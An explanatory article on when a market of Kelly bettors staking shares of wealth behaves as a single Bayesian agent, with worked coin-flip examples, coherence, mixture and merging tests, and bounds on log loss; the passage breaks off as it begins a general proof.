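# When a group of agents betting shares of wealth behaves as a single Bayesian agent

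## Betting, wealth shares and what counts as one Bayesian agent

A betting market combines many people's opinions into one number, the price. If a claim that pays 1 when a coin lands heads sells for 0.35, that price looks like the traders' collective probability of heads, 35%. After the flip, those who staked more on the actual outcome have more money, so their opinions have more influence on the price in the next round. Bayesian learning has a similar structure. A single reasoner spreads probability over several hypotheses, predicts by averaging over them, and after each observation shifts probability towards the hypotheses under which that observation was likely.

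For one kind of bettor in one kind of market, the two procedures yield the same numbers at every step. This result matters to anyone who builds or judges a group of forecasters and wants to know whether to treat the group's prices as one agent's beliefs. A member needs only some wealth and some beliefs of its own, so it may be a person, a program or a hypothesis inside a program.

### Probabilities and Bayes' rule

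A Bayesian assigns a degree of belief between 0 and 1 to every possibility under consideration, and the degrees of belief over a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1. A hypothesis is an account of how the observations arise that is specific enough to give each one a probability. The distribution over hypotheses is called the prior before the evidence arrives and the posterior afterwards.

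The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes how an agent gets from prior to posterior in two steps. The agent sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one again. The ratios between the remaining probabilities don't change.

Take a coin and two hypotheses about it. Under one, heads has probability 0.6 on every flip; under the other, 0.1. With a prior of one half on each, there are four possibilities for the first flip:

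| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads has probability 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Heads has probability 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The probability of heads is the sum of the first column, 0.35. If the coin lands heads, the tails column drops to zero, and dividing 0.30 and 0.05 by 0.35 gives the new weights, 6/7 and 1/7. This is Bayes' rule: the posterior of a hypothesis equals its prior times the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the observation. The forecast for the next flip is then 6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 37/70, or about 0.529. The hypotheses themselves are unchanged, so the rise from 0.35 comes entirely from their new weights.

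### Claims, prices and odds

The basic instrument in such a market is a claim with price m that pays 1 if a stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Bookmakers usually quote odds instead of prices. At odds of b to 1, a winning bettor gains b for each unit risked. The equivalent price is m = 1/(1 + b), so even odds correspond to a price of 0.5, and odds of about 1.86 to 1 correspond to a price of 0.35.

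Someone who gives the outcome probability p expects the claim to pay p on average, and so has reason to buy below that price and sell above it. That is why people read prices as probabilities. When traders disagree, the price is a compromise between their probabilities that depends on how they bet.

A bundle of one claim on each possible outcome pays 1 whatever happens. If nobody takes a cut, the bundle costs 1, so the claims' prices sum to 1. A racetrack or bookmaker that keeps a margin charges more than 1 for the bundle.

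### Kelly betting

Someone who believes a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and who can bet at even odds, maximises expected wealth by staking everything on heads at each flip. Expected wealth then grows by 20% a round, reaching about 6.2 times the starting sum after ten rounds. But a single tails wipes the bettor out, and by the bettor's own estimate the chance of having any money left after ten rounds is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

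Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied a gambler who receives results over a noisy private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets, and looked for the stake that makes the gambler's capital grow fastest in the long run. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of their capital each round on a 60% chance at even odds, the growth rate is 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f). This rate is highest at f = 0.2, where capital grows by about 2% a round. With probability one, a gambler who stakes this fraction eventually gets ahead of one who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stays ahead.

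Kelly betting is usually defined as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth at each bet, which amounts to maximising the growth rate. The logarithm is used because repeated bets multiply wealth, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which the law of large numbers applies. Kelly stated explicitly that it has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. The argument therefore requires the gambler to reinvest winnings. Kelly's counterexample is a gambler who is allowed to bet one dollar a week and cannot reinvest winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on whichever outcome has the highest expected return.

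The rule takes a simpler form when the bettor can stake money on every outcome and the prices sum to one. Let a(s) be the fraction of wealth W that the bettor places on outcome s, with the fractions summing to one. These fractions are the bettor's stake distribution. If s occurs, the bettor ends with W × a(s)/m(s), where m(s) is the price of s. The expected logarithm of final wealth is

log W + Σ p(s) log a(s) − Σ p(s) log m(s).

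The prices appear only in the last term, which the bettor cannot influence, so the bettor chooses the stakes to maximize Σ p(s) log a(s). Adding a little money to the stake on outcome s raises this sum at the rate p(s)/a(s). At the best split this ratio must be the same for all outcomes, since otherwise moving money from an outcome with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio would increase the sum. The beliefs and the stakes each sum to one, so the ratio is 1 and a(s) = p(s). The bettor therefore stakes money in proportion to belief and ignores the posted odds, as Kelly remarked with some surprise.

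The proportional rule requires only that the prices sum to one, even if they are far from the coin's true probabilities. This is a weaker condition than "fair" odds in Kelly's paper, which match the true probabilities. Staking all of one's wealth on every flip is not reckless, because opposite bets cancel. A bettor with 100 who puts 60 on heads and 40 on tails at even odds is in the same position as one who bets 20 on heads and keeps 80.

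When a bettor's probability p exceeds the market price m, the net bet is a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) uses this formula throughout. When p is below m, the bettor stakes a fraction (m − p)/m of wealth on the opposite outcome. If a bookmaker keeps a margin, bets that cancel each other lose money, so the bettor has to hold some cash back, and the best stakes then depend on the odds.

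### Two bettors and a coin

Suppose a group has two members, Ada and Ben, who each have 100. Ada assigns heads a probability of 60% on every flip and Ben assigns it 10%, regardless of how earlier flips landed. A member's wealth share is their wealth divided by the group's total, so Ada and Ben each have a share of one half.

Suppose they bet only with each other. Their bets balance when Ada wants as many claims on heads as Ben wants on tails, which happens at a price of 0.35. Ada's net bet is (0.6 − 0.35)/0.65 of her wealth, or 38.46, which buys 109.89 claims on heads. Ben's is (0.35 − 0.1)/0.35 of his, or 71.43, which buys 109.89 claims on tails at 0.65 each. The two stakes add up to what the winner will collect. The price of 0.35 is also the average of their two beliefs, weighted by wealth.

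If the coin lands heads, Ada has 171.43 and Ben 28.57, so their wealth shares are 6/7 and 1/7. These equal the posteriors of the two hypotheses in the earlier calculation, and their next trading price is 37/70, which is the Bayesian forecast. If the coin lands tails, the shares become 4/13 and 9/13 and the next price is about 0.254, again as Bayes' rule requires. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that wealth shares match the posteriors, and prices the Bayesian forecasts, for any number of Kelly bettors.

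Ada and Ben would end up with the same shares if they bet with an outside bookmaker instead of each other. At even odds, heads would leave Ada with 120 and Ben with 20. The total would fall from 200 to 140, but the ratio would still be six to one, because both face the same price and it cancels out.

The example is idealised. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that members take the price as given, meaning that nobody tries to move it or treats it as a clue to what the others know. This is hard to accept in a market of two people, but easier in a large market or in a group of programs whose designer imposes the rule.

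Different fields each found part of the equivalence. Kelly's paper dealt with a single gambler. For groups, economists usually cite Rubinstein (1974), *An aggregation theorem for securities markets*, and a further paper from 1976. Norman (2026), *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs*, credits these two papers with showing that traders with logarithmic utility have a "consensus belief" in a complete market, where they can bet on every distinguishable outcome. This means that one representative trader, whose belief is a weighted average of theirs, can stand in for them all. Beygelzimer and colleagues present their pricing formula as a simplified derivation of Rubinstein's result. They extend it from prices to learning by adding that the winnings redistribute wealth by Bayes' rule. Ada and Ben's beliefs come from Garrabrant (2022), *Geometric Rationality*, a sequence of online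 posts. One post, *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, defends Kelly betting as a way of giving each of a person's hypotheses proportional influence, and is the source of the idea that a group of bettors should be replaceable by one.

### The coherence test

"The group behaves as a single Bayesian agent" can mean at least three things, which differ greatly in strength. In the weakest sense, the group's successive prices are conditional probabilities of one joint distribution over whole sequences of outcomes. The coherence test checks for this, and Ada and Ben's market passes it. Multiplying prices along each path gives 0.185 for two heads, 0.165 for heads then tails, 0.165 for tails then heads and 0.485 for two tails. These sum to one, and conditioning on earlier outcomes recovers every price.

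The trouble is that nearly everything passes. Take any rule, however foolish, that names a positive price for heads and a positive price for tails after every possible record of past flips, with the two prices summing to one. Multiply along each path. The products are positive and sum to one, so they form a joint distribution, and by construction the prices are its conditional probabilities. (The prices have to be positive because no division can recover the prices that follow an outcome priced at zero.)

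For infinite sequences, the same conclusion follows from the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, use it to show that every sequence of one-step predictions corresponds to exactly one probability law. *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (2022) states that the forecaster may choose the one-step distributions arbitrarily. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) lists a 1984 work by Dawid among those that made this point earlier.

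The table compares Ada and Ben's market with three invented ones that open at the same price. In the frozen market, the price never moves. In the drifting market, the price moves to 0.5 after the first flip, however the coin lands. In the reversal market, the traders are sure that the next flip will differ from the last.

| Market | Opening price of heads | Price after heads | Price after tails | Implied probability of heads, then tails | Implied probability of tails, then heads |
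|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 0.35 | 0.529 | 0.254 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Frozen | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| Drifting | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| Reversal | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.3325 | 0.6175 |

All four markets pass, because each has prices that some Bayesian would set, though in the reversal market that Bayesian would need very unusual beliefs about coins. An outside observer has even less to go on, since the coin follows only one path and the observer never learns what the prices would have been on the others. We therefore learn almost nothing about a group from a report that its one-step prices are "consistent with Bayesian updating".

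### Sure losses over time

The coherence test constrains the group only when it also trades claims that span more than one step, because an early price can then contradict a later one. A Dutch book is the standard way to show what is wrong with such a contradiction. It is a set of bets that the agent considers fair individually but that together lose money whatever happens. In the simplest kind, all the bets are offered at once. For example, an agent that assigns probability 0.75 to a proposition and 0.30 to its negation will pay 75 for a claim that pays 100 if the proposition is true, and 30 for a claim that pays 100 if it is false. The agent spends 105 and receives 100 either way, so it loses 5.

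A diachronic Dutch book does the same with bets placed at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe in four bets, due to the philosopher David Lewis, and it carries over directly to the coin. Suppose that before the first flip the group will buy or sell two-flip claims at the probabilities of Ada and Ben's market, while everyone knows that its price for heads will stay frozen at 0.35 after the flip. A bookmaker begins by selling the group three claims, each at the group's own probability times the payoff:

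- a claim that pays 100 if both flips land heads, for 18.50
- a claim that pays 52.86 if the first flip lands tails, for 34.36
- a claim that pays 17.86 if the first flip lands heads, for 6.25

The group has paid 59.11. If the first flip lands tails, the group collects 52.86 and the other two claims are worthless. If it lands heads, the group collects 17.86 and sells the two-heads claim, which is now just a bet on the next flip, back to the bookmaker at the group's new price of 35. The total is 52.86 in both cases, so the group loses 6.25 however the first flip lands.

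The bookmaker can profit without knowing anything about the coin, because the group prices heads on the second flip at 0.529 conditional on heads on the first, but will quote 0.35 once the first flip has landed heads. If the later price is instead higher than the conditional price, the bookmaker reverses the bets. In William Talbott's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent who will move to 0.6 when the earlier probabilities imply 0.5 loses two cents whatever happens.

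A converse theorem shows that an agent who updates by Bayes' rule is safe from such books. Both results rest on assumptions that a group may not meet. The bookmaker must know the deviant rule before the first flip, so no one can plan a sure profit against a group whose later prices nobody, including the group, can predict. The possible pieces of evidence must also be mutually exclusive and cover every case, as heads and tails do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gallow's 2019 proof that even an agent who follows Bayes' rule can face a sure loss when the possible pieces of evidence overlap.

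Philosophers disagree about whether being open to a Dutch book is irrational, since a person can always decline to bet. A group that must quote prices to all comers cannot decline, and its designer bears the loss as an ordinary cost. Still, avoiding Dutch books is a low standard. The traders in the reversal market would meet it if they priced their two-flip claims by the same strange rule as their one-flip claims.

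### The mixture test

A more demanding reading fixes which Bayesian the group has to be. The joint distribution behind the prices must be the average of the members' own distributions, weighted by starting wealth. Such a weighted arithmetic average is a mixture, or linear pool. For Ada and Ben, the probability of any particular sequence with h heads and t tails has to be

½ × 0.6^h × 0.4^t + ½ × 0.1^h × 0.9^t.

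To run the full test, an observer uses the members' starting wealth and stated probabilities to compute the price that the mixture implies after each outcome, then compares it with the actual price. One flip is enough to distinguish the frozen market from Ada and Ben's, since the mixture implies a price of 0.529 after heads and the frozen price is 0.35.

Often the members' beliefs are not recorded in that much detail. If the members hold fixed beliefs about independent repeated events, two signs of failure are visible without the full calculation.

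One is that the order of outcomes affects the price. The formula depends only on the counts h and t, so one head and one tail must lead to the same price in either order (about 0.464 in Ada and Ben's market). Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable when reordering the outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture of independent repetitions. Order effects therefore rule out a mixture of fixed beliefs under any weights, not just the wealth shares.

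Fortini and Petrone restate two conditions on one-step predictions that are together equivalent to exchangeability. First, the prediction may depend on past outcomes only through their counts. Second, at every point, the probability of seeing heads and then tails next must equal that of tails and then heads. The second condition is easy to overlook. In the drifting market, the price after one flip does not depend on the outcome, which is consistent with the first condition. But the market violates the second, because the probabilities in the last two columns of the table are 0.175 for heads then tails and 0.325 for tails then heads.

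The other symptom is a price outside the range of the members' beliefs. An average of 0.6 and 0.1 with positive weights lies between them, so even after a hundred heads in a row the price can only approach 0.6. The reversal market fails this check immediately. The check also works when members learn, provided that the observer compares the price with the members' beliefs at that moment. The order check no longer works in that case, because a member who thinks that heads tends to follow heads has good reason to care about order, and a mixture that includes such a member will respond to order too.

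In simulations by Beygelzimer and colleagues, checking whether the order of outcomes matters distinguishes two markets that differ only in how much the members bet. Both markets had 100 members with fixed beliefs who bet on a long run of independent events. When the members bet the full Kelly amount, their wealth after 10 successes in 15 trials almost exactly matched the curve that Bayes' rule gives for that count, whatever the order of the outcomes. When they bet only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price tracked a discounted frequency in which each outcome counted 0.96 times as much as the one after it. Because recent outcomes moved this price more than old ones, no mixture of the members' fixed beliefs could have produced it.

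A market can show neither symptom and still not be a mixture of its agents' beliefs. In the frozen market, the order of outcomes doesn't matter and 0.35 is well within range. By de Finetti's theorem, that market is a mixture, but all its weight is on a belief of 0.35, which neither Ada nor Ben holds.

### The merging test

The third reading concerns bets as well as prices. Suppose some members are replaced by one agent with their total wealth and the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. The group passes the merging test if this changes no net bet and no later price. The test matters to a designer deciding whether two forecasting programs should enter a market as two accounts or one, and to anyone worried that members could gain influence by merging or splitting.

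Suppose Ada and Ben bet with an outside bookmaker at even odds. Ada's net bet is 20 on heads and Ben's is 80 on tails, so together they bet a net 60 on tails. A single agent who replaced them, with wealth of 200 and a 35% belief in heads, would put 70 on heads and 130 on tails, which is also a net 60 on tails. The bookmaker therefore couldn't detect the replacement from this bet.

For the replacement to match Ada and Ben on the second flip, its "wealth-weighted beliefs" must start as the average of their whole distributions over sequences. After heads on the first flip, Ada has 120 and bets 24 on heads, while Ben has 20 and bets 16 on tails, for a net bet of 8 on heads. The replacement has 140. If it still gave heads 35%, it would bet 42 on tails, and everyone in the market could see the swap. If it started with the average over sequences, it treats the first flip as evidence about which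 of them is right and now gives heads 37/70, so at even odds it bets exactly 8 on heads.

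## Setting up the bets so that wealth follows Bayes' rule

The simplest way to build such a group is to run it as a racetrack betting pool, an arrangement called pari-mutuel betting. Members bet money on the possible outcomes, and those who backed the outcome that occurs divide the whole pool in proportion to their stakes on it. The stakes determine the odds, which nobody sets in advance. Cherkashin, Farmer and Lloyd (2009) point out in *The Reality Game* that if the track takes no cut and members bet all their money every time, the payouts are equivalent to Bayesian inference. They credit the observation to a 1991 textbook by Cover and Thomas and a 1993 paper by the economists Blume and Easley.

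### The procedure

1. Give each member a share of the starting wealth equal to the prior probability that its forecasts are the right ones. Equal shares express no preference.
2. Before each round, list the possible outcomes so that exactly one will occur, and collect each member's probability for every outcome. Members may use anything they have seen so far.
3. Stake each member's whole wealth, splitting it across the outcomes in proportion to that member's probabilities.
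4. Divide the money on each outcome by the money in the whole pool. The result is the outcome's price, and the prices together are the group's forecast.
5. When the outcome is known, pay each member its stake on that outcome divided by the price. The other stakes pay nothing.
6. Carry the new wealth into the next round and return to step 2.

Barbu and Lay (2011), in *An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification*, use a more general version of this loop to combine classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. Every classifier starts with the same budget, and each labelled training example is one round. They also allow stakes that depend on the price, so a member can bet less on a claim as its price rises. Stakes and prices then determine each other, so the operator has to solve for the price numerically, whereas the stakes in step 3 require only addition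 and division. Barbu and Lay's fast method usually needed ten steps or fewer, and they used a slower search in under 0.1% of cases.

The rounds have to run one after another, each using the wealth left from the previous round. *Combinatorial Modelling and Learning with Prediction Markets* (Hu, 2012) describes a "batch" alternative for a stored set of cases, in which each member splits their starting wealth into equal pieces, bets one piece on each case and adds up the results. This departs from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the returns instead of adding them. If Ada and Ben bet this way on one head and one tail, Ada ends with 58% of the wealth, while the Bayesian posterior is 73%.

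### Deriving the price and the payout

Count the group's total wealth as 1. Let wᵢ be member i's wealth share and aᵢ(s) the fraction of its wealth that it stakes on outcome s. The pool has 1 to pay out whatever happens, so it can issue exactly one claim on each outcome, which members may own in fractions. The price of that claim is all the money staked on it:

m(s) = Σ wᵢ aᵢ(s).

The prices sum to one because each member's stakes do. Barbu and Lay prove that these are the only prices that keep total wealth constant under every outcome, and that all of them must be positive. When stakes equal beliefs, the formula becomes m(s) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(s), the wealth-weighted average of the members' probabilities.

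The price is the same if members keep their spare cash and trade only their net bets, as Beygelzimer and colleagues assume. With two outcomes and a price of m, a Kelly bettor wants

wᵢ (pᵢ − m) / (m(1 − m))

claims on the first outcome, where a negative number means claims on the other one. Every buyer needs a seller, so these quantities must sum to zero. The denominator is the same for everyone and drops out, leaving Σ wᵢ (pᵢ − m) = 0. Since the shares sum to one, m = Σ wᵢ pᵢ.

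For the payout, note that member i owns a fraction wᵢ aᵢ(s)/m(s) of the claim on s. If s occurs, that fraction is the member's new share. With stakes equal to beliefs,

new wealth = old wealth × probability given to what happened ÷ price.

This is Bayes' rule with different labels. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, matches the terms: old wealth is the prior, the member's probability is the likelihood, the price is the overall probability of the observation, and new wealth is the posterior.

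Fixed stakes of the kind in step 3 give each member the same position as the purchases that *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) derives from logarithmic utility, which are w(p − m)/m claims on each outcome. A member who stakes everything in proportion to belief receives w × p/m claims on each outcome. Subtracting w complete bundles, which are as good as cash because they pay w whatever happens, leaves w × p/m − w, or w(p − m)/m. Storkey objects to fixed stakes because no sensible bettor would put the same amount on an outcome whatever its price. Although the gross stakes don't depend on the price, the net bet does, in the way Storkey requires. A builder can use whichever form is easier to program.

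The table runs the pool for Ada and Ben when the first flip lands heads.

| | Ada | Ben | Pool | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting wealth | 100 | 100 | 200 | |
| Staked on heads | 60 | 10 | 70 | 0.35 |
| Staked on tails | 40 | 90 | 130 | 0.65 |
| Wealth after heads | 171.43 | 28.57 | 200 | |
| Wealth share | 0.857 | 0.143 | 1 | |
| Staked on heads, second flip | 102.86 | 2.86 | 105.71 | 0.529 |
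| Staked on tails, second flip | 68.57 | 25.71 | 94.29 | 0.471 |

Ada and Ben reach the same shares and prices as when they traded only their net bets. A second head would take the shares to 36/37 and 1/37 and the price to 0.586. A tail would instead take the shares to 8/11 and 3/11.

Chaining the payouts over many rounds shows that the pool passes the mixture test. After any sequence of outcomes, a member's share is its starting share, times the probability it gave to the whole sequence, divided by the product of the prices along the way. The shares sum to one, so

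product of the prices = Σ (starting share × member's probability for the sequence).

The left side is the probability of the sequence implied by the prices, and the right side is the mixture of the members' distributions, weighted by starting wealth. The members' beliefs need not be fixed. They may learn from the flips, as long as they bet according to their current beliefs. Hu describes the result as Bayesian model averaging, in which the identity of the right member is a hidden variable and the wealth shares are the posterior distribution over that variable.

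### Wealth follows the stakes

Steps 4 and 5 use only the members' stakes, so the result extends beyond Kelly bettors. If all wealth is staked and the prices sum to one, wealth shares always obey Bayes' rule over the members' stake distributions, whatever the members believe. Even if a member chooses its stakes arbitrarily, they function as a hypothesis about the outcome, and the member's share of wealth changes accordingly.

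Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, write the wealth dynamics in this general form for any investment rule. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, compare these dynamics to natural selection, which acts on an organism's expressed characteristics and affects its genes only through them. Similarly, a market redistributes wealth according to what traders do with their money, so their reasons matter only through their actions.

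Suppose Ada still believes that heads has a 60% chance but stakes 80% on it, while Ben stakes his beliefs as before. The opening price is 0.45. After heads, the shares are 8/9 and 1/9, and the next price is 0.722. A Bayesian who began with equal confidence in a coin with an 80% chance of heads and one with a 10% chance would have the same numbers, but neither Ada nor Ben believes in the 80% coin. The price is now above both members' beliefs, which is one sign of a failed mixture test.

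Stakes must equal beliefs for the group to be Bayesian over its members' beliefs, and a one-line argument proves it. The payout formula says that

new share × price = old share × stake.

By Bayes' rule, posterior × forecast = prior × likelihood. If the group's wealth shares and prices are those of a Bayesian over the members' beliefs, then new share × price equals posterior × forecast, so every member with any wealth must stake exactly what it believes. Conversely, if every such member stakes its beliefs, the group's shares and prices are those of a Bayesian.

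Anyone diagnosing a faulty group can therefore start by finding the members whose stakes differ from their beliefs and working out which distribution each is in effect betting on. These include members that bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount and members whose attitude to risk differs from a Kelly bettor's.

A partial result survives even when some members bet strangely. Dividing one member's wealth by another's cancels the price they both face:

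new ratio = old ratio × (stake of i on what happened ÷ stake of j on what happened).

The wealth ratio between two members who stake their beliefs therefore follows Bayes' rule, however the others bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues report this in simulations where only some bettors followed Kelly. The prices may not follow Bayes' rule, though, because they average everyone's stakes, including those that don't match the bettor's beliefs.

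The identity also means that a member that stakes nothing on an outcome loses all its wealth when that outcome occurs, and can never win any back. A Bayesian likewise permanently discards any hypothesis under which the observation was impossible. Easley and colleagues therefore consider only strategies that put at least a small minimum on every outcome, which they note rules out learning methods that choose a single asset each round. A builder can impose such a minimum in step 3, though each member's payouts will then depend on its adjusted stakes. The minimum also prevents an outcome that nobody bet on from occurring, in which case its price would be zero and the pool would have no winner to pay.

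The identity also holds regardless of how the outcomes arise. Cherkashin and colleagues study a coin whose bias responds to the betting. In one version, the probability of heads equals the share of money on heads. They simulated 29 players with evenly spaced fixed stakes and equal starting wealth. One player always ended up with nearly all the money, and the first few tosses largely determined which one. The shares obeyed Bayes' rule throughout, even though the coin had no fixed probability of heads. A group whose published forecasts affect events could settle on an answer in the same way.

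### How far the price can lag behind the best member

Under Bayes' rule, wealth moves towards members who predicted well. Log loss is a natural way to measure the benefit. Each time an outcome occurs, a forecaster's loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave that outcome. The loss is 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. These losses are in nats because the logarithm is natural.

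Let L be the total log loss of the prices over a run of rounds, and Lᵢ the total log loss of member i's own probabilities. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that for every member of a full-Kelly group,

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the member's starting share. The proof takes three steps. Each round multiplies the member's share by its probability for the actual outcome and divides it by the price. Over the whole run, these factors multiply to e^(L − Lᵢ), so the final share is wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ). No share can exceed 1, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

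With 100 equal members, each starts with 1/100 of the wealth, and ln 100 is about 4.6. The prices' total log loss can therefore exceed the best member's by at most 4.6 nats, however long the run. This means the prices give the actual sequence at least a hundredth of the probability that the best member gave it. Averaged over the run, the limit is about 0.03 nats a round for 150 rounds and less than 0.0005 a round for 10,000. The limit grows slowly with group size, reaching only 9.2 nats for 10,000 equal members.

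The proof makes no probabilistic assumptions, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes and the members' predictions to make the prices look as bad as possible. It also holds for members whose stakes don't match their beliefs, provided that Lᵢ is the loss computed from their stakes.

By the same calculation, a member's final share divided by its starting share equals e^(L − Lᵢ). The logarithm of this ratio is exactly how far the member has outpredicted the prices, and an auditor can calculate it from the accounts. A member whose share has risen from 1% to 20% has outpredicted the prices by ln 20, or 3.0 nats. After one head and one tail, Ada's share has risen from 0.5 to 8/11. The total log loss is 1.80 nats for the prices and 1.43 for Ada, a difference of 0.37, which could be at most 0.69.

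The prices' total log loss also can't be lower than that of the member who turns out to be best, because the probability the prices give to the whole sequence is an average of the members' probabilities, and an average can't exceed its largest term. Blume and Easley reach a similar conclusion for the long run of their example economy, where redistributing wealth can't make the market more accurate than its best-informed trader. They also show that when no trader's beliefs are correct, wealth flows to the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth, measured by the expected gap in log loss.

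Shifting wealth to the better forecaster can make the market's forecast worse. If the true chance of heads is 0.35, Ada and Ben's market opens at exactly the right price, although neither of them believes it. On average, Ada's forecasts incur 0.13 nats more log loss per flip than the true probability would, and Ben's incur 0.23 more. Ada therefore ends up with nearly all the money, and the price moves to her forecast of 0.6. The bound still holds because it compares the market's prices only with the members' forecasts, which are both wrong in this case.

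### The simulated market

In the full-Kelly simulation described earlier, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave the 100 members equal shares of the wealth and drew their beliefs uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The event had a true probability of 0.5 in each of 150 independent rounds. The price stayed very close to the event's observed frequency throughout.

After 10 successes in 15 rounds, the members' wealth matched a Beta distribution with parameters 11 and 6. This is the posterior of a Bayesian who starts with all values of the probability equally likely and then sees 10 successes and 5 failures. Its height at belief p is proportional to p^10 × (1 − p)^5. It peaks at two thirds, where a member has about 3.4 times its starting wealth. That is 2.3 times the wealth of a member with belief 0.5 and 72 times that of a member with belief 0.3. Its mean is 11/17, or about 0.647, which is roughly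 where the price should be.

Beygelzimer and colleagues call the fit "essentially perfect", which is expected because the payout formula makes the wealth of a member with belief p proportional to p^10 × (1 − p)^5 after those 15 rounds. The only approximation comes from using 100 scattered beliefs instead of a continuous range. The simulation is useful for checking the arithmetic and testing new code, but it isn't evidence that real traders bet this way.

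### Conditions the set-up depends on

Taking the price as given is against members' interests in a small pool, because a large stake on an outcome raises its price. If Ada knows Ben's stakes and allows for her own effect on the price, she maximises her expected log wealth by staking only 35.9% on heads, not 60%. The opening price then falls from 0.35 to 0.229, and a head raises her share to 0.782 instead of the 0.857 given by Bayes' rule. In a pool of 100 equal members with the same opening price, a member with Ada's beliefs would lower its stake only to about 59.7%. If a designer computes the stakes in code, members can't choose them directly, but a member that cares about its wealth can get the same result by misreporting its beliefs.

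A bookmaker's margin also breaks the equivalence. Suppose a bookmaker charges 0.55 for a claim on either side of the coin, so Ada and Ben each back only one side and keep the rest of their money as cash. After heads, Ada has 109.09 and Ben has 22.22, a ratio of 4.9 to 1 instead of the 6 to 1 given by Bayes' rule. If members must instead stake everything in a pool and the operator keeps 10% of every payout, their wealth shrinks by the same factor and their shares are unaffected.

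Withdrawals matter for the same reason. In Blume and Easley's example, the traders consume part of their wealth every period, but the market is still "a Bayesian learner" because they all save the same fraction. If Ada saved 95% of her wealth each round and Ben saved 90% of his, the ratio of her wealth to his would grow by an extra 5.6% a round. After 20 rounds, the ratio would be almost three times what the evidence justified. A builder who charges members for computing time or gives extra wealth to poor performers should check for this effect.

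Members must not treat the price as evidence of what others know. A member that adjusts its belief towards the price bets according to a blend of its own belief and the market's, and the pool then updates over that blend. Collecting all the beliefs before publishing any price prevents this within a round, although members can still learn from earlier rounds' prices.

Finally, each round needs a settled outcome. Beuoy's method lets forecasters trade again while an event is still in progress, and values their existing bets at the current price. In Beuoy's example, Bob and Alice start with equal wealth and give a basketball team an 80% and a 50% chance of winning, so they trade at a price of 65%. After the first quarter, Bob's estimate drops to 50% and Alice's stays at 50%. The price falls to 50%, and Bob's share of the wealth to 45%. By the final quarter both estimates are 80%, their bets have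 cancelled out, and Bob has 41% of the wealth whether or not the team wins.

Beuoy reads these shares as credibility, and they can be a useful score. In 10,000 simulated games, final wealth identified the correct model 96% of the time against a rival that overreacted to recent points, compared with 73% for average log loss. But in another test, where the rival used the wrong fixed probability for each point, average log loss did better, by 80.5% to 76.3%. Bob's 45% share is also not a posterior given the first-quarter score. No claim paid out on that score, so neither forecaster had staked a probability on it, and the payout formula had no likelihood to use.

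## Merging and splitting members

Anyone who builds a betting group has to decide what counts as a member, because two programs can share an account and one program can hold several accounts. A group of Kelly bettors passes the merging test whenever the prices sum to one, so this decision doesn't affect the net bets or prices. This is Garrabrant's main argument for Kelly betting in *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, which illustrates it with two bettors and a friend called Marge.

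### Marge and the pair

Ada and Ben have 100 each. Ada gives heads a 60% chance, and Ben gives it 10%. Marge has 200. She knows what Ada and Ben believe and thinks each is equally likely to be right, so she gives heads 35%. All three bet at even odds with a house, an outside party that accepts any bet at its posted prices. The first coin flip lands heads.

| | Ada | Ben | Ada and Ben together | Marge |
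|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting wealth | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Staked on heads | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Staked on tails | 40 | 90 | 130 | 130 |
| Net bet | 20 on heads | 80 on tails | 60 on tails | 60 on tails |
| Wealth after heads | 120 | 20 | 140 | 140 |
| Staked on heads, second flip | 72 | 2 | 74 | 74 |
| Staked on tails, second flip | 48 | 18 | 66 | 66 |
| Net bet, second flip | 24 on heads | 16 on tails | 8 on heads | 8 on heads |

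The last two columns match in every row. They would also match if the first flip landed tails, since each side would then hold 260 and bet 128 on tails next.

After the head, Marge's belief and the pair's wealth-weighted average both stand at 37/70, as in the earlier calculation.

### Why the match holds at any prices that sum to one

The odds need not be even. Suppose the house charges q(s) for a claim on outcome s, and these prices sum to one. Member i has wealth Wᵢ and gives s the probability pᵢ(s). Let W be the group's total wealth and P(s) = Σ Wᵢ pᵢ(s)/W its wealth-weighted average belief.

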